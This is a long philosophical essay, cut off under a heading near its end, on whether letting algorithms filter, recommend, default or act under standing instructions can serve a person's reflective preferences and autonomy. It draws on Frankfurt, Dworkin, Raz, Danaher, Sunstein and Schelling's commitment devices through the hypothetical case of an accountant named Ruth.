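# Whether delegating choices to algorithms can serve a person's reflective preferences and autonomy

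## What it is to delegate a choice, and what reflective preferences and autonomy are

Delegating a choice to an algorithm means letting software narrow, recommend, pre-set or make a choice that a person would otherwise make alone. People do this when they watch whatever a video app plays next, follow the route a map app shows or let a pension website pick the fund. Danaher, in *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants*, treats this as outsourcing a mental task, much like paying an accountant to file a tax return. He adds that a tool that removes one task usually creates others. Someone who adds up on paper, for example, no longer has to keep the numbers in their head, but has to write them down and follow a procedure.

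People disagree about whether this kind of delegation can make a person more self-governing. Defenders argue that it frees attention for the choices that matter and can serve what people want on reflection instead of on impulse. Some critics, following John Stuart Mill, answer that people become self-governing only by making choices themselves. Others object that people have no settled preferences for the algorithm to serve, or that it serves whoever built it. The dispute is about people's choices in their own lives. Decisions that institutions make about people, such as who gets a loan, raise separate problems of fairness and accountability.

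Ruth, a hypothetical thirty-nine-year-old accountant at a building firm, faces three choices that an algorithm can make or help with. An algorithm picks the short videos she watches in the evenings, a choice that comes up hundreds of times a week and hardly matters on any single occasion. Every autumn she has to choose a health-insurance plan for the coming year from about sixty. A comparison website offers to help, and she can check the bills afterwards. She is also wondering whether to leave accountancy and train as a nurse, and has begun asking an AI careers adviser about it. She may face that choice once in twenty years, and it will probably change what she cares about.

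### Four degrees of delegation

The lightest form of delegation is filtering, in which the system removes some options and the person chooses among the rest. If the comparison site hides every plan that excludes Ruth's doctor, she compares eleven plans instead of sixty. She no longer decides which plans to consider, and she will not know what the site left out unless it discloses it.

A system that recommends goes further and singles out one option, but Ruth still decides whether to take it. Danaher thinks most present assistants work at about this level. They take over the effort of thinking a choice through, and the user still makes the choice, but from options the system has selected.

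A default is the option that takes effect if the person does nothing. Suppose the site enrols Ruth in the plan it rates best unless she objects by mid-December. The only decision left to her is whether to object, and she can miss it by not opening the email.

Finally, a system can act under a standing instruction. Ruth tells a program to move her each autumn, without asking, to the cheapest plan that covers her doctor and her two prescriptions. She chose the rule and can revoke it, but she does not choose the particular plan, and if her doctor leaves the network the program has to infer what she would have wanted. How far this counts as running her own life depends on which of two conceptions of an autonomous life one accepts. Wall distinguishes them in *Autonomy and Options*. On the first, people must keep making their own decisions. On the second, it is enough that they autonomously chose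 the life they now lead, even if it leaves them few decisions. A standing instruction fits easily with the second conception, but fits with the first only if Ruth keeps it under review. Wall adopts the first, though he grants that making binding commitments is an important way for people to lead their lives on their own terms.

Real systems combine these degrees of delegation. Ruth's video feed filters millions of clips, ranks the rest, and starts the next one by default, leaving her to swipe or stop. A careers service might filter vacancies, recommend nursing, and send off applications under a standing instruction, though she would still have to do the job herself. A higher degree of delegation does not always mean more influence. A filter that never shows Ruth nursing could shape her life more than a default she can see and undo.

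### Four kinds of preference

A system that chooses for Ruth presumably ought to aim at what she wants, which can mean at least four things. A momentary preference is what a person is inclined towards at the moment of choice. A revealed preference is one inferred from behaviour, such as clicks, purchases or watch time. A stated preference is what a person reports wanting when asked. A reflective preference is what a person wants after considering their goals, values and circumstances.

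All four can differ on a video feed. At eleven on a Tuesday night, Ruth feels like watching more stand-up comedy. The app, which counts watch time, has inferred that she likes quarrels, because earlier she played a clip three times to make out what two drivers were shouting at each other. When she installed the app, she ticked "cooking" on a list of interests, mainly because she had to tick something. On Sunday, while talking with a friend about how she spends her evenings, she concluded that she would like to watch ten minutes of anatomy lessons, in case she does retrain, and then sleep. Her Sunday preference is partly about when to stop watching, and no ordering of videos can satisfy that part.

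A reflective preference is not by definition the worthier one. Ruth, a tired accountant, might think it over and decide that she needs comedy.

Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, built a browser extension for YouTube Shorts, a feed of very short videos, based on much the same distinctions. They give several reasons why the kinds of preference differ. Feeds learn from behaviour, but cognitive biases make behaviour an unreliable guide to real interest. People's goals also change, while their daily scrolling keeps moving the feed away from what they once asked for. Barua and colleagues separate reflective from stated preferences because people often cannot state their reflective preferences on demand, having not yet worked out how their competing goals fit together. Their illustrative user, Alice, asks for more scientific fun facts. Her request is sincere but incomplete, because when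 the extension asks her about a clip on human culture, she finds that she wants facts of that sort too. She also watches several video-game clips before noticing that they have drawn her in. Some philosophers and psychologists doubt that reflection uncovers a preference that already existed.

### Desires about desires

Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, gives a standard philosophical account of how people can stand back from their own wants. He calls a desire to do something a first-order desire, and a desire to have or not to have some desire a second-order desire. A smoker who wants a cigarette, for example, may also have a second-order desire not to want it. Frankfurt uses "will" for the first-order desire that moves a person to act, and "second-order volition" for wanting a particular desire to be one's will. He distinguishes second-order desires from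 volitions with the example of a physician who treats addicts and wants to feel a craving for the drug in order to understand them. The physician does not want the craving to move him to act, so he has the second-order desire but not the volition.

Frankfurt then compares two addicts who have the same craving and always give in to it. One, the unwilling addict, hates his addiction and wants his desire to abstain to win. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, may reason well about how to get the drug but never considers whether he wants to be moved by his desire for it. The unwilling addict can meaningfully say that the force moving him is not his own. He lacks freedom of the will, which for Frankfurt means being free to want what one wants to want. Frankfurt draws this definition by analogy with freedom of action, which is being free to do what one wants to do.

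Ruth at eleven at night may or may not be a mild case of Frankfurt's unwilling addict. The Cosmos Institute's *What You Want To Want*, an essay that applies Frankfurt's ideas to phones, distinguishes whether people endorse their appetite for the feed on reflection from whether they can stick to that judgment. Regret does not settle whether they can stick to it, since most people also wish they slept more.

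A reflective preference differs from a second-order desire. Ruth's considered view that she needs a plan with low hospital charges is reflective, but it is about insurance, not her desires. Frankfurt also concedes in a footnote that people may form second-order volitions without serious thought about what is at stake, so these volitions need not be reflective.

In *The Concept of Autonomy*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin (1981) asks for more than this. He links autonomy to critical reflection on one's first-order motivations. He holds that people are autonomous only when they identify with the influences that motivate them and make those influences their own, and that the process of identifying must itself meet certain procedural constraints. Suppose that a year of watching has brought Ruth to approve wholeheartedly of three hours of video a night. Her desires pass Frankfurt's test, but Dworkin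 would also want to know how she came to approve, and whether anyone had manipulated her into it. He need not demand that she invent her values from nothing. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical*, nobody could do that, and the capacity to assess one's desires critically is enough.

Frankfurt writes in his paper that a person can feel the lack of a free will even when his will matches his second-order volitions, if the match is "not his own doing but only a happy chance". But he also sees nothing incoherent in another agency being responsible for a person's having a free will. Both remarks bear directly on delegation. If a filter keeps the quarrels off Ruth's screen and she goes to bed when she had wanted to want to, the first remark makes it important whether she arranged this herself, but the second allows that her will could be free even if something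 else were responsible.

### Why the higher desire should count

A well-known objection to Frankfurt's scheme is that a second-order desire is just another desire, so it is unclear why it should represent what the person really wants. If Ruth's wish not to be moved by the feed has authority over her wish to watch because it is a desire about that wish, then a third-order desire would have authority over it in turn, and the series has no natural end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) also reports the objection that manipulation or oppression can distort people's judgements about themselves as well as their cravings, and that reflective judgements are often mere rationalisation. Ruth's guilt about her evenings, for example, might reflect her mother's values rather than her own.

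Frankfurt first replied that a decisive commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders. Someone who wants, without reservation, to be moved by the desire to concentrate on their work leaves no further question open. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, he later appealed instead to satisfaction, an absence of restlessness or resistance towards one's motives. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) classes Frankfurt's approach as structural and contrasts it with the procedural approach of Dworkin and others. Procedural writers try to stop the regress by requiring something of the reflection itself, for instance that nothing has distorted it or that it has the right kind of causal history.

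Both replies have problems. A person's satisfaction does not show that their motives are their own, because manipulation can produce contentment too. An appeal to causal history needs some way to tell corrupting influences from an ordinary upbringing, and Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, point out how hard it is to draw that line without being arbitrary. Other philosophers cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* look elsewhere for the person's own point of view. Gary Watson finds it in judgements about what is worth doing, and Michael Bratman finds it in longer-term plans. The evidence needed to show that a program had Ruth's authority to keep her off the feed would differ under each of these theories.

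A preference that someone reached through reflection can also become outdated. In *Autonomy, Evidence-Responsiveness, and the Ethics of Influence*, Niker, Felsen and colleagues discuss a thought experiment about Pat, a seventy-year-old who decided fifty years ago that children flourish only if their parents are married. Nobody manipulated him, and the belief fits with his other values. His son's children are flourishing outside marriage, but he cannot bring himself to reconsider. Niker and colleagues conclude that autonomy requires people to be able to revise their values in light of new evidence, as well as to check them against one another. If they are right, a program that accurately carries out what Ruth decided at thirty could be serving a preference over which she no longer exercises much autonomy.

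### Options, influence and other people

The accounts so far mostly concern what goes on in a person's mind. The philosopher Joseph Raz also considered the person's situation. On Danaher's reading, Raz holds that an autonomous choice requires a rationale the person can understand, an adequate range of valuable options, and independence from coercion and manipulation.

If the comparison site names one plan without giving reasons, and Ruth signs, the first condition looks doubtful. Danaher answers that she may still understand why she defers to the site, perhaps because its earlier picks saved her money. He sees a serious problem only when deferring has become automatic.

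Raz illustrates the options condition with a man who has fallen into a pit. Nobody pushed him, but he cannot lead his life on his own terms because all the choices left to him are trivial. Wall argues that more options are not always better, partly because people have an interest in closing off options, as they do when they marry, and partly because some options tempt people into paths they had resolved not to take. But he adds that people also need to meet new possibilities that might lead them to revise their plans. A filter that removes options can therefore help or harm a person's autonomy. Cutting sixty insurance plans to eleven may remove nothing Ruth cares about, while a careers adviser that leaves out nursing deprives her of an important option.

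Coercion is fairly easy to recognise. Danaher's example is a health app that threatens its user with higher premiums for ignoring its advice. Manipulation is harder to recognise. Ordinary nudging arranges a choice so that people tend towards one option, as when a canteen puts the fruit at eye level. The legal scholar Karen Yeung calls it "hypernudging" when a system keeps rearranging the options as it learns from a person's behaviour. Danaher takes hypernudging seriously as a threat but thinks it differs from ordinary nudging only in degree.

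Proponents of relational accounts of autonomy, which grew largely out of feminist criticism, object that all this leaves out other people. Some hold that social relations help produce autonomy, others that they are part of what autonomy is. If Ruth grew up believing that a wife's career comes second, and on calm reflection she endorses staying where she is, some relational theorists would deny that her endorsement makes the decision autonomous. Their opponents reply that a theory that requires people to hold the right values is no longer neutral about how to live. Bonicalzi and colleagues add that recommender systems now help shape the surroundings in which people act, so the design of those systems affects people's opportunities for autonomy.

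### Agency and autonomy

Agency is the capacity to act effectively and get what one wants. Autonomy is self-government, or living by one's own aims and standards. Philosophers more often use the words "freedom" and "autonomy" for this distinction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, freedom concerns the ability to act and, on some views, the resources and power to make one's desires effective, while autonomy concerns whether those desires are independent and authentic.

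A person can gain agency or autonomy without gaining the other. A feed that finds Ruth the comedy she craves in half a second increases her agency with respect to that craving, which she may wish she did not have. Frankfurt imagines someone who has lost their freedom of action without noticing, but who still forms desires and makes up their mind as freely as before. If Ruth thinks hard, resolves to retrain and then cannot pay the fees, she lacks the agency to do it, but on Frankfurt's view her will may be as free as ever. Raz would be less sure, because on his view a severe enough lack of options also counts against autonomy.

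The insurance case shows why the distinction matters for evidence. A program that saves Ruth nine hundred dollars a year has plainly helped her get something she wants, but the saving does not show whether the program applied her standards or different ones, or whether she would stand by its trade-off between price and coverage.

Autonomy also varies from one part of a life to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of an addicted smoker, who may be autonomous in general but unable to control this one habit. Ruth could likewise be in charge of her career but not her evenings, so anyone who claims that a system makes her more autonomous has to say in which part of her life.

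Ruth keeps one kind of authority however much she delegates. The entry *Personal Autonomy* argues that people who follow someone else's advice still have to judge for themselves that they should follow it. But it calls this only the form of self-government, and compares a person who has nothing more to a political leader with official status but no real power. Ruth could authorise each choice by accepting every suggestion a system makes, and that would not settle whether she governs herself.

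## The case that handing over a choice can be an act of self-government

Comparing sixty insurance plans takes several evenings, which Ruth could have spent working out whether she wants to be a nurse. One long-standing argument for delegation starts from this limit on how much thinking a person can do. In *An Introduction to Mathematics* (1911), the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead argued that civilisation advances as people become able to perform more important operations without thinking about them. He rejected the familiar advice that people should always think about what they are doing. He compared acts of thought to cavalry charges, which are limited in number, need fresh horses and should be saved for decisive moments.

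### The attention argument

Danaher turns Whitehead's remark into an argument for AI assistants, which he says he does not intend to be formally valid. It has five steps:

1. Thinking is hard and people can do only so much of it, so attention that goes to trivial matters is lost to important ones.
2. It is good for people to have the time and ability to think about important things.
3. It would therefore be good if people spent less thought on trivial matters and more on important ones.
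4. AI assistants reduce the thought that people spend on trivial matters.
5. It would therefore be good to hand more mental operations to AI assistants.

The argument is weakest in the move to step 5, which assumes that people will spend the saved effort on something more important. Step 3 calls for less thought about trivial things and more about important ones, but step 4 supports only the first change. If Ruth saves five hours on insurance and spends them on something no more important, the first four steps can all be true without her gaining what Whitehead had in mind. Danaher credits this criticism to the technology writer Nicholas Carr, who adds that reliance on software weakens the mind, leaving people less capable of important thought than before. The conclusion is also too broad, because step 4 is about trivial matters, while step 5 is about handing over "more mental operations"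 without specifying which.

Danaher accepts that people probably get worse at tasks they stop doing, but he denies that this is always a loss. His bank began sorting his spending into categories and suggesting budgets. He no longer tries to track his spending in his head, and he saves more each month. The example supports his point about skill better than Whitehead's point about attention. Danaher had tried to budget several times and given up out of boredom, so the software can hardly have freed much of his attention.

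Danaher's more general reply depends on whether thinking is worth doing for its own sake or only for its results. He wants to keep reading philosophy articles himself because that thinking is worth doing for its own sake. He advises against using an assistant when the task is valuable in itself, the loss of ability is likely to spread widely, and the practical benefit is slight. Comparing deductibles is not valuable in itself for Ruth, but she would have more reason to hesitate before letting a program do her thinking about what kind of work she finds worthwhile.

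Danaher also thinks Whitehead and Carr both overlook people whose attention is already overstretched. He draws on Sendhil Mullainathan and Eldar Shafir, who argue that people short of money, food or time become absorbed in the shortage and do worse at other things. In one study he cites, people short of income scored up to fifteen IQ points lower in fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and had weaker impulse control. An assistant that took over some of the load might give such people what Mullainathan and Shafir call "slack" and make them better able to deal with the shortage. This is a more modest hope than Whitehead's, because it doesn't require people to use the time saved for great thoughts. But the finding that scarcity impairs thinking does not show that software would help. A budgeting app, for example, may add to a poor household's load with forms to fill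 in and alerts to read.

The argument so far concerns good thinking, which is different from self-government, but the two are connected because reflection takes attention. If autonomy requires people to examine their own motives critically, as Dworkin holds, then someone who never has a free hour will find it hard to be autonomous. The connection holds only if the person decides what is trivial, as Whitehead's general chooses his own decisive moments. Ruth is healthy and regards choosing insurance as a chore, but for a colleague with kidney disease it might be the most important decision of the year, and a program that treated it as routine would save effort the colleague needed to spend.

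### Choosing not to choose

A second argument applies whatever people do with the time they save. In *Choosing Not to Choose*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2014) starts from the observation that people often would rather have someone else choose for them. They may lack what he calls "bandwidth", or they may know that they are badly informed or prone to bias. Many people, for example, would rather leave the choice of a health or retirement plan to an institution they trust, and some would pay a good deal for the service.

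On this view, declining to choose can express a person's agency as much as choosing does. Ruth has a preference about insurance plans, but she has an equally genuine preference about how to spend November. Suppose a government required everybody to compare all the available plans because it believed that citizens should take an active interest in their health care. Ruth has already asked the comparison site to do this for her, so the government would be overriding what she wants for the sake of her own good, which is the usual meaning of paternalism. Sunstein calls this "choice-requiring paternalism" and concludes that the line between letting people choose and being paternalistic towards them is often illusory.

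He objects to asking people to choose only when they cannot decline. If they can decline and take a default, he considers the request a form of libertarian paternalism, which steers people while leaving them free to do otherwise, and he often finds such requests attractive.

The argument works best when someone has actually decided to delegate. Sunstein also includes people who would choose not to choose if asked, but that is a weaker basis for it. If Ruth never opens the email about her default plan, we can't tell from her silence whether she would gladly have left the choice to the site or had strong views and missed the deadline.

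### The costs of deciding and the costs of error

To decide when people should choose for themselves and when they should leave the choice to others, Sunstein looks mainly at the burden of making the decision, including time, effort and worry, and at the harm from getting it wrong. Other things being equal, the better arrangement is the one with less burden and harm in total.

Some invented figures show how the test applies to Ruth. If she chooses alone, she spends five hours reading about plans, which costs her $150 because she values her time at $30 an hour. Suppose she also has a 50% chance of picking a plan that turns out $800 worse for her than the best one available. Her expected cost of error, the loss multiplied by its probability, is then $400, so choosing alone costs $550 in all.

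If Ruth delegates, she spends forty minutes checking the site's pick, time worth $20. Suppose the pick is wrong only one time in four, but each mistake costs $1,000, perhaps because the site overlooked one of her prescriptions. The expected cost of error is then $250, so delegating costs her $270 in total, $280 less than choosing for herself.

Of that gain, $150 comes from better choices and $130 from saved time. Delegating could therefore be worthwhile even if the site chose worse than Ruth. If its expected error rose to $500, compared with her $400, the total would be $520, still less than the $550 total if she chose alone. Choosing alone becomes the better option only once the site's expected error passes $530. People often hire help for the same reason. A partner in a law firm may type faster than her secretary and still be right not to do her own typing.

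Ruth may be unable to get the numbers for this calculation. To know that the site's expected error is $250, she would need to know how often it goes wrong for people like her, and the company that runs it is most likely to have that information. She could investigate, but the time she spent would add to her cost of deciding. Ten hours of investigation would cancel the whole advantage in the first year, though it might be worthwhile if she used the site for several years.

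The test also depends on a settled standard for what counts as an error. For insurance, Ruth can more or less agree that money and access to her doctor are the standard by which an $800 mistake is a mistake. Sunstein elsewhere wants the standard to be people's own judgement of what makes them better off. There is no obvious way to put a figure on error in her choice between accountancy and nursing, because she has to decide on the standard as part of the choice. Five years on a ward would probably change what she counts as a good working life.

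The totals also leave out how choosing affects the chooser. Ruth might enjoy comparing policies, or learn enough about insurance this year to choose well for the next ten, or get worse at reading a policy if the site always does it for her. One could try to add these effects as further costs and benefits, but it is harder to add whether an arrangement leaves her in charge. Two sites could each cost Ruth $270 even if only one applied her own standards, and the test could not distinguish them.

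### Choice engines

The case for delegation becomes stronger if the system can correct a person's particular mistakes. Sunstein (2024) calls such systems "choice engines" in *Brave New World?*, a draft of an article published the following year. A choice engine takes information about a person and their preferences and returns one or more recommendations. A buyer might ask for a laptop that costs less than $1,200, weighs under three pounds and runs for eight hours on a charge. The engine need not use AI, since a simple rule about what similar buyers prefer could produce a list.

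Sunstein wants personal recommendations because measures aimed at everybody often help the wrong people. Calorie labels seem to affect people without self-control problems more than people with them. Home energy reports save households money on average, but some people would pay not to receive them. In one large sample, the average person would pay about a dollar to avoid seeing graphic warnings on sugary drinks. A measure can therefore change average behaviour as intended and still leave people worse off overall, by making healthy people more anxious and unhealthy people ashamed. A choice engine could in principle intervene only where a person needs and wants help.

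A choice engine could supply missing information and counteract bias. Sunstein concentrates on present bias, the tendency to give too much weight to immediate costs and benefits. People may refuse a car that costs $800 more today and saves $8,000 in fuel over ten years. He calls the losses that people impose on their future selves "internalities". Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues, whom he cites, found that car buyers valued a dollar of future fuel costs, already discounted to present value, at only 16 to 39 cents of the purchase price. An engine could show buyers the purchase price and fuel costs together and rank the cars as good, better and best.

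Sunstein acknowledges that the evidence of bias is mixed. Some research finds that buyers respond strongly to changes in petrol prices, and that telling them more about fuel economy does not change which car they choose. They may care more about other features. The reason for their choice matters for autonomy. An algorithm that draws attention to fuel costs helps a buyer who overlooked them do what they would want on reflection. But if a buyer has considered the costs and still prefers a fast car, correcting that choice would replace their reflective preference with someone else's.

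Sunstein also assumes, without arguing for it at length, that a person remains the same person over time and that rational people take their whole lives into account. Someone who regarded the person they will be in ten years as nearly a stranger might feel no obligation to save fuel money for them. Sunstein allows for a reasonable discount on the future, since people may die and money can earn interest. He also says that patience can be excessive, because impatience sometimes leads people to leave a bad relationship or job. A careers adviser that treated all of Ruth's restlessness as present bias would probably keep her in accountancy.

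Choice engines can be more or less forceful. In Sunstein's discussion of retirement plans, the mildest kind offers a menu of suitable options and is not paternalistic. A moderately paternalistic engine might make certain plans, such as those with high fees, harder to choose by showing an "are you sure?" prompt or requiring extra clicks. A highly paternalistic one might allow only the plan it rated best. People could also choose how much information they get, with either a "Keep It Simple" or a "Tell Me Everything" engine. He suggests the system might assign people to one of these by default, according to what it predicts they would choose if they were informed and unbiased. A person would then have delegated the choice of engine too, perhaps without noticing.

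Sunstein also tried ChatGPT as a choice engine. He said that he lived in a suburban house and liked large dogs, and asked which breed to get. It listed eight, and he judged the answer excellent and close to his own tastes. This shows that a chatbot can produce a sensible list in seconds, but it is little evidence of the personalisation his argument relies on, because he gave the program only two facts about himself and it named well-known large dogs. Sunstein already knew a lot about dogs, whereas someone who needed the advice would have been less able to judge it.

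### Liberal AI and the freedom to opt out

In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) connects choice engines to the liberal tradition. Liberals defend freedom of choice partly out of respect for autonomy and dignity, and partly because they think individuals know things about their own lives that officials do not. Sunstein calls the second reason epistemic and associates it with Mill and the economist Friedrich Hayek. Mill argued that outsiders who interfere in a person's affairs must rely on general presumptions, which are likely to be wrong or misapplied in the particular case. Hayek argued that central planners cannot gather the knowledge scattered among millions of people.

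AI weakens the epistemic ground because it may have more information than an official, and in some respects more than the chooser. According to Brendan McCord's *Brave New Nudge*, a critical essay on the paper published by Cosmos Institute, Sunstein argues that AI can identify a person's missing information and biases, and predict what they will want next year, better than they can. Mill's outsider had only general presumptions about women of thirty-nine, but a system with Ruth's medical claims and pharmacy records can estimate her bills next year under each of the sixty plans, which she could not do in her head.

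That advantage is mainly about means. The system may predict Ruth's costs better than she can, but that doesn't establish how much she is willing to pay for certainty, or whether she would accept a narrower choice of hospitals to save forty dollars a month. It could try to infer these preferences from her past behaviour or ask her. AI can therefore plausibly undermine the claim that choosers know the facts best, but the claim that they know best what matters to them is harder to displace. Sunstein's own emphasis on the diversity of tastes and values gives some support for treating the two claims separately.

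Sunstein argues that people should be free to ignore even a system that knows better, because different people care about different things and designers may be ignorant or self-interested. Personalised engines can accommodate the differences, and the freedom to refuse gives people some protection against bad designers. He holds that such engines can correct mistakes while preserving autonomy and respecting dignity. This claim depends largely on the freedom to refuse. As the Cosmos Institute essay presents Sunstein's reading of Hayek, coercion is what turns a person into a tool of someone else's ends, and an engine that lets people opt out does not coerce them. McCord replies that a person who has long relied on the engine may lose the judgement that makes opting out worth anything.

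How much freedom an opt-out preserves also depends on how easy it is to use. Opting out takes Ruth almost no effort if she can reject the site's plan with one click and see the other fifty-nine. It takes more if she has to wait on the telephone for an hour, though she has the same legal right in both cases. The moderately paternalistic engine deliberately uses warnings and extra clicks to make some refusals harder. Even when opting out is easy, inertia can keep people from doing it. Sunstein notes that automatic enrolment may harm people who would do better outside a plan but never get round to leaving it.

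He does not treat freedom of choice as absolute, either. In *Brave New World?* he calls it a presumption that concerns about welfare can override when present bias is widespread and the losses are large. Readers who would keep the right to opt out even where people choose badly, because it protects self-government, cannot rely on his welfare argument alone. They need to rely more on the appeal to autonomy and dignity in *Liberal AI*.

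### Raz's conditions, one by one

Danaher also tests AI assistance against Raz's conditions for an autonomous choice, taking them one at a time.

Machine-learning systems can make it hard to meet the demand for a comprehensible rationale, because even specialists may be unable to work out why a system made a particular recommendation. Danaher thinks how serious this problem is depends on how much understanding autonomy requires. If a system offers several recommendations, the user still has to think about why to choose one of them. If a site shows Ruth three plans, with the premium and hospital charges for each, she can reason about which to choose even if she cannot see how the site ranked the other fifty-seven. If it recommends only one plan and she takes it, her reasons for doing so have to be reasons for trusting the site.

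Danaher argues that assistance may improve the range of options a person chooses from. The psychologist Barry Schwartz argues that beyond a certain point, extra options make people freeze and leave them with more regret about whatever they choose. Danaher concedes that the evidence for this "paradox of choice" is mixed, and that some studies suggest people avoid getting stuck by using rules of thumb. But applying rules of thumb also takes effort, which a filter can take over. His argument therefore holds even if sixty plans would not have paralysed Ruth, as long as she would have needed a rough way to ignore most of them, such as looking only at insurers she had heard of, and a filter can exclude them on better grounds.

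He goes on to suggest that filtering can bring lower-order and higher-order preferences into harmony, as Frankfurt's account of the will requires. An assistant could learn what a person prefers and show only options consistent with it, so that the person chooses among things they approve of wanting. This might help Ruth, who wants to watch quarrels in the evening but also wants not to act on that desire. If the filter removes the quarrels, her wish to learn some anatomy and go to sleep is more likely to prevail. With time, the craving itself may fade.

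Whether an assistant supports self-government depends on which preference it has learned. An app that learns from watch time would offer Ruth more quarrels. To help her act on her second-order desire, the app needs other evidence of it, such as an instruction she gave on Sunday. The app could also bring her desires into harmony by wearing down her objection to the quarrels, but Dworkin would question approval produced that way. Danaher's suggestion shows that a filter could serve a person's second-order desires, but it gives no reason to expect this of a filter trained on clicks.

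Danaher considers independence from manipulation the most difficult condition to meet. People who grow comfortable letting a system choose for them may come to trust it, and others can abuse that trust. He grants that most assistants come from companies with commercial aims, and that a few companies control much of the technology. His main reply is that no arrangement of options is neutral and that nobody's preferences are entirely their own. For centuries the Church shaped the choices of ordinary Europeans more restrictively than any app does. He adds that having only a few powerful companies also means there are only a few parties to hold responsible when something goes wrong, and that people can often choose a smaller, more specialised tool.

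The comparison with the Church answers critics who think AI has ended an earlier age of independent choice, but it does less to reassure Ruth. If all influences were equivalent because they all come from outside, manipulation would not exist. Danaher thinks it does exist, and that individuals need the law's help to deal with its worst forms.

His rule of thumb for everyday use is that an assistant is probably worth using when the options are overwhelming and the user has no strong objection to its maker's motives or power. It is probably best avoided when the options are few and the motives are abhorrent. In between, the user has to weigh the difficulty of the choice against their objections to the maker. Ruth has sixty insurance plans to choose from, so a filter could help her if she can find a site whose incentives she accepts. Her choice between staying in accountancy and training as a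 nurse has only two main options, so a filter would help less, and she should be more particular about who built the adviser.

### When the decision to defer is one's own

Delegation loosens the connection between a person and what gets done. Danaher imagines telling his partner that he has done the vacuuming when a robot did it. He can take credit for buying the robot and setting it to run, but he cannot honestly feel pride in the clean floor. He thinks this is acceptable for tasks like vacuuming, for Whitehead's reason. The defender of delegation can go further and say that pride in the work is separate from authority over it. A man who hires a builder to extend his house can still call the extension his, even though he didn't lay the bricks.

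In its strongest form, the view is that people still govern themselves when a system acts on their behalf, provided they have thought about whether to defer and can take the decision back. Suppose that in October Ruth finds out how the comparison site earns its money and how it ranks plans. She decides that low hospital charges matter more to her than a low premium. She tests the site on last year's bills and sees that it would have chosen well. She then instructs it to choose for one year and puts a date in her calendar to review the results. On this view, when the site enrols her in November with an insurer she has never heard of, she is still governing herself.

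Although Ruth did not compare that plan with its rivals, she can explain why she has it, she set the standard for judging it, and she can leave. Raz's conditions appear to hold, with the rationale being her reason for trusting the site. Frankfurt worried about people whose wills are in order only by luck, but that worry has little force here because Ruth made the arrangement herself. A colleague who insists on choosing for himself might pick the plan with the most familiar logo an hour before the deadline. He would have made the final choice personally, but it is hard to believe that he would have governed himself better than Ruth in choosing insurance.

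Cosmos Institute's *Is algorithmic mediation always bad for autonomy?* describes a similar shift in aviation, where the pilot becomes a supervisor when the autopilot takes over. The essay argues that in such cases people have less autonomy at the moment of execution but regain it in design and oversight, where they write the rules, set the boundaries and review unusual cases. It also argues that this may not be enough, because people need practice in deliberating to do it well. Still, the example shows that people can hand over individual decisions without giving up control.

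Both conditions in the strong view are demanding. A decision to defer is considered only if the person knows roughly what they are handing over, and most people who install a video app have never decided to let it fill their evenings. The decision is revocable only if the person can leave without great difficulty and can tell when leaving would be wise. Danaher treats people's own sense of whether a choice has made them happy as authoritative, and he advises them to stop using an assistant whose choices have not. That works fairly well for films but badly for insurance, since Ruth could be content with a plan that costs her nine hundred dollars more than one she never saw. On the date in her calendar, she therefore has to look at the alternatives as well. If she enrolled in nursing school on an adviser's word, she could stop consulting the adviser at any time, but she could not recover the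 two years.

Ruth has the opposite problem in the evenings. On Sunday, she can decide, after some thought, to let a filter keep quarrels off her screen. If that decision is fully revocable, she can undo it with one tap at eleven on Tuesday night, when she is tired and curious about a quarrel.

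## Using an algorithm to hold oneself to an earlier decision

On Sunday, Ruth can foresee what she will want on Tuesday night. She could set the app to close at half past ten and stay closed until morning, even if she asks it to reopen. This would be a commitment device, an arrangement made in advance that makes a plan harder to abandon. According to the self-control argument for delegation, people often know when they will act against their own plans, and software can carry out a plan when the person would abandon it.

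People used commitment devices long before software. They put the alarm clock across the room so they had to get out of bed to turn it off. Americans paid into Christmas savings accounts, sometimes for less interest than an ordinary account earned, because the bank made it awkward to withdraw the money early. The economist Thomas Schelling named the study of such tactics in *Egonomics, or the Art of Self-Management* (1978), and both examples come from his later essay *The intimate contest for self-command* (1980).

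### Ulysses, the planner and the doer

Schelling observed that people sometimes behave as if they had two selves, one who wants clean lungs and another who adores tobacco, each trying to get control. He meant this not as a theory of the self but as a way to show that people can manage themselves with the tactics they would use on somebody in their care. For example, an adult who scratches mosquito bites while asleep can wear mittens to bed, just as a parent would put mittens on a child.

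The most famous commitment device is in the *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them to tie him tighter if he begs for release. In *Ulysses Revisited*, Jon Elster (2000) argues that people can sometimes benefit from having fewer options, although in most of life they reasonably want more. As Verbeek (2007) explains Elster's definition, people commit themselves when they act now to remove some of the options they would otherwise have later.

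Elster thinks a person prefers whatever they would choose if offered the alternatives, so nobody can really choose against their preferences. On this view, Ulysses needs the rope because once he prefers to join the Sirens, he will go to them unless something physically stops him. In *Ulysses’ will*, Paglieri counts using such constraints as genuine self-control but distinguishes it from willpower. If Ruth's app closes at half past ten, she has controlled her evening without resisting anything.

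Hersh Shefrin and Richard Thaler (1978) turned the idea of two selves into an economic model in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, the working paper behind their 1981 article. They describe a person as an organisation with one planner and a series of doers, one for each period of life. The doer for period *t* chooses that period's consumption, *c*ₜ, and cares only about the immediate satisfaction it brings, *Z*ₜ(*c*ₜ). The planner does not consume, but has preferences over the satisfaction of all the doers together, *V*(*Z*₁, …, *Z*ₜ, …). All the doers draw on the same lifetime income, so whatever today's doer spends is unavailable to later ones.

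The planner is therefore much like an employer whose staff have their own aims, and Shefrin and Thaler expect people to control themselves in the ways that organisations control their members. Their model explains why people choose to restrict themselves, which standard consumer theory does not. If people have a single consistent set of preferences, they cannot gain by restricting their own choices, so a Christmas account that pays no interest should attract nobody. A planner who expects to be overruled in October values the account because of the restriction.

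### How a preference reverses

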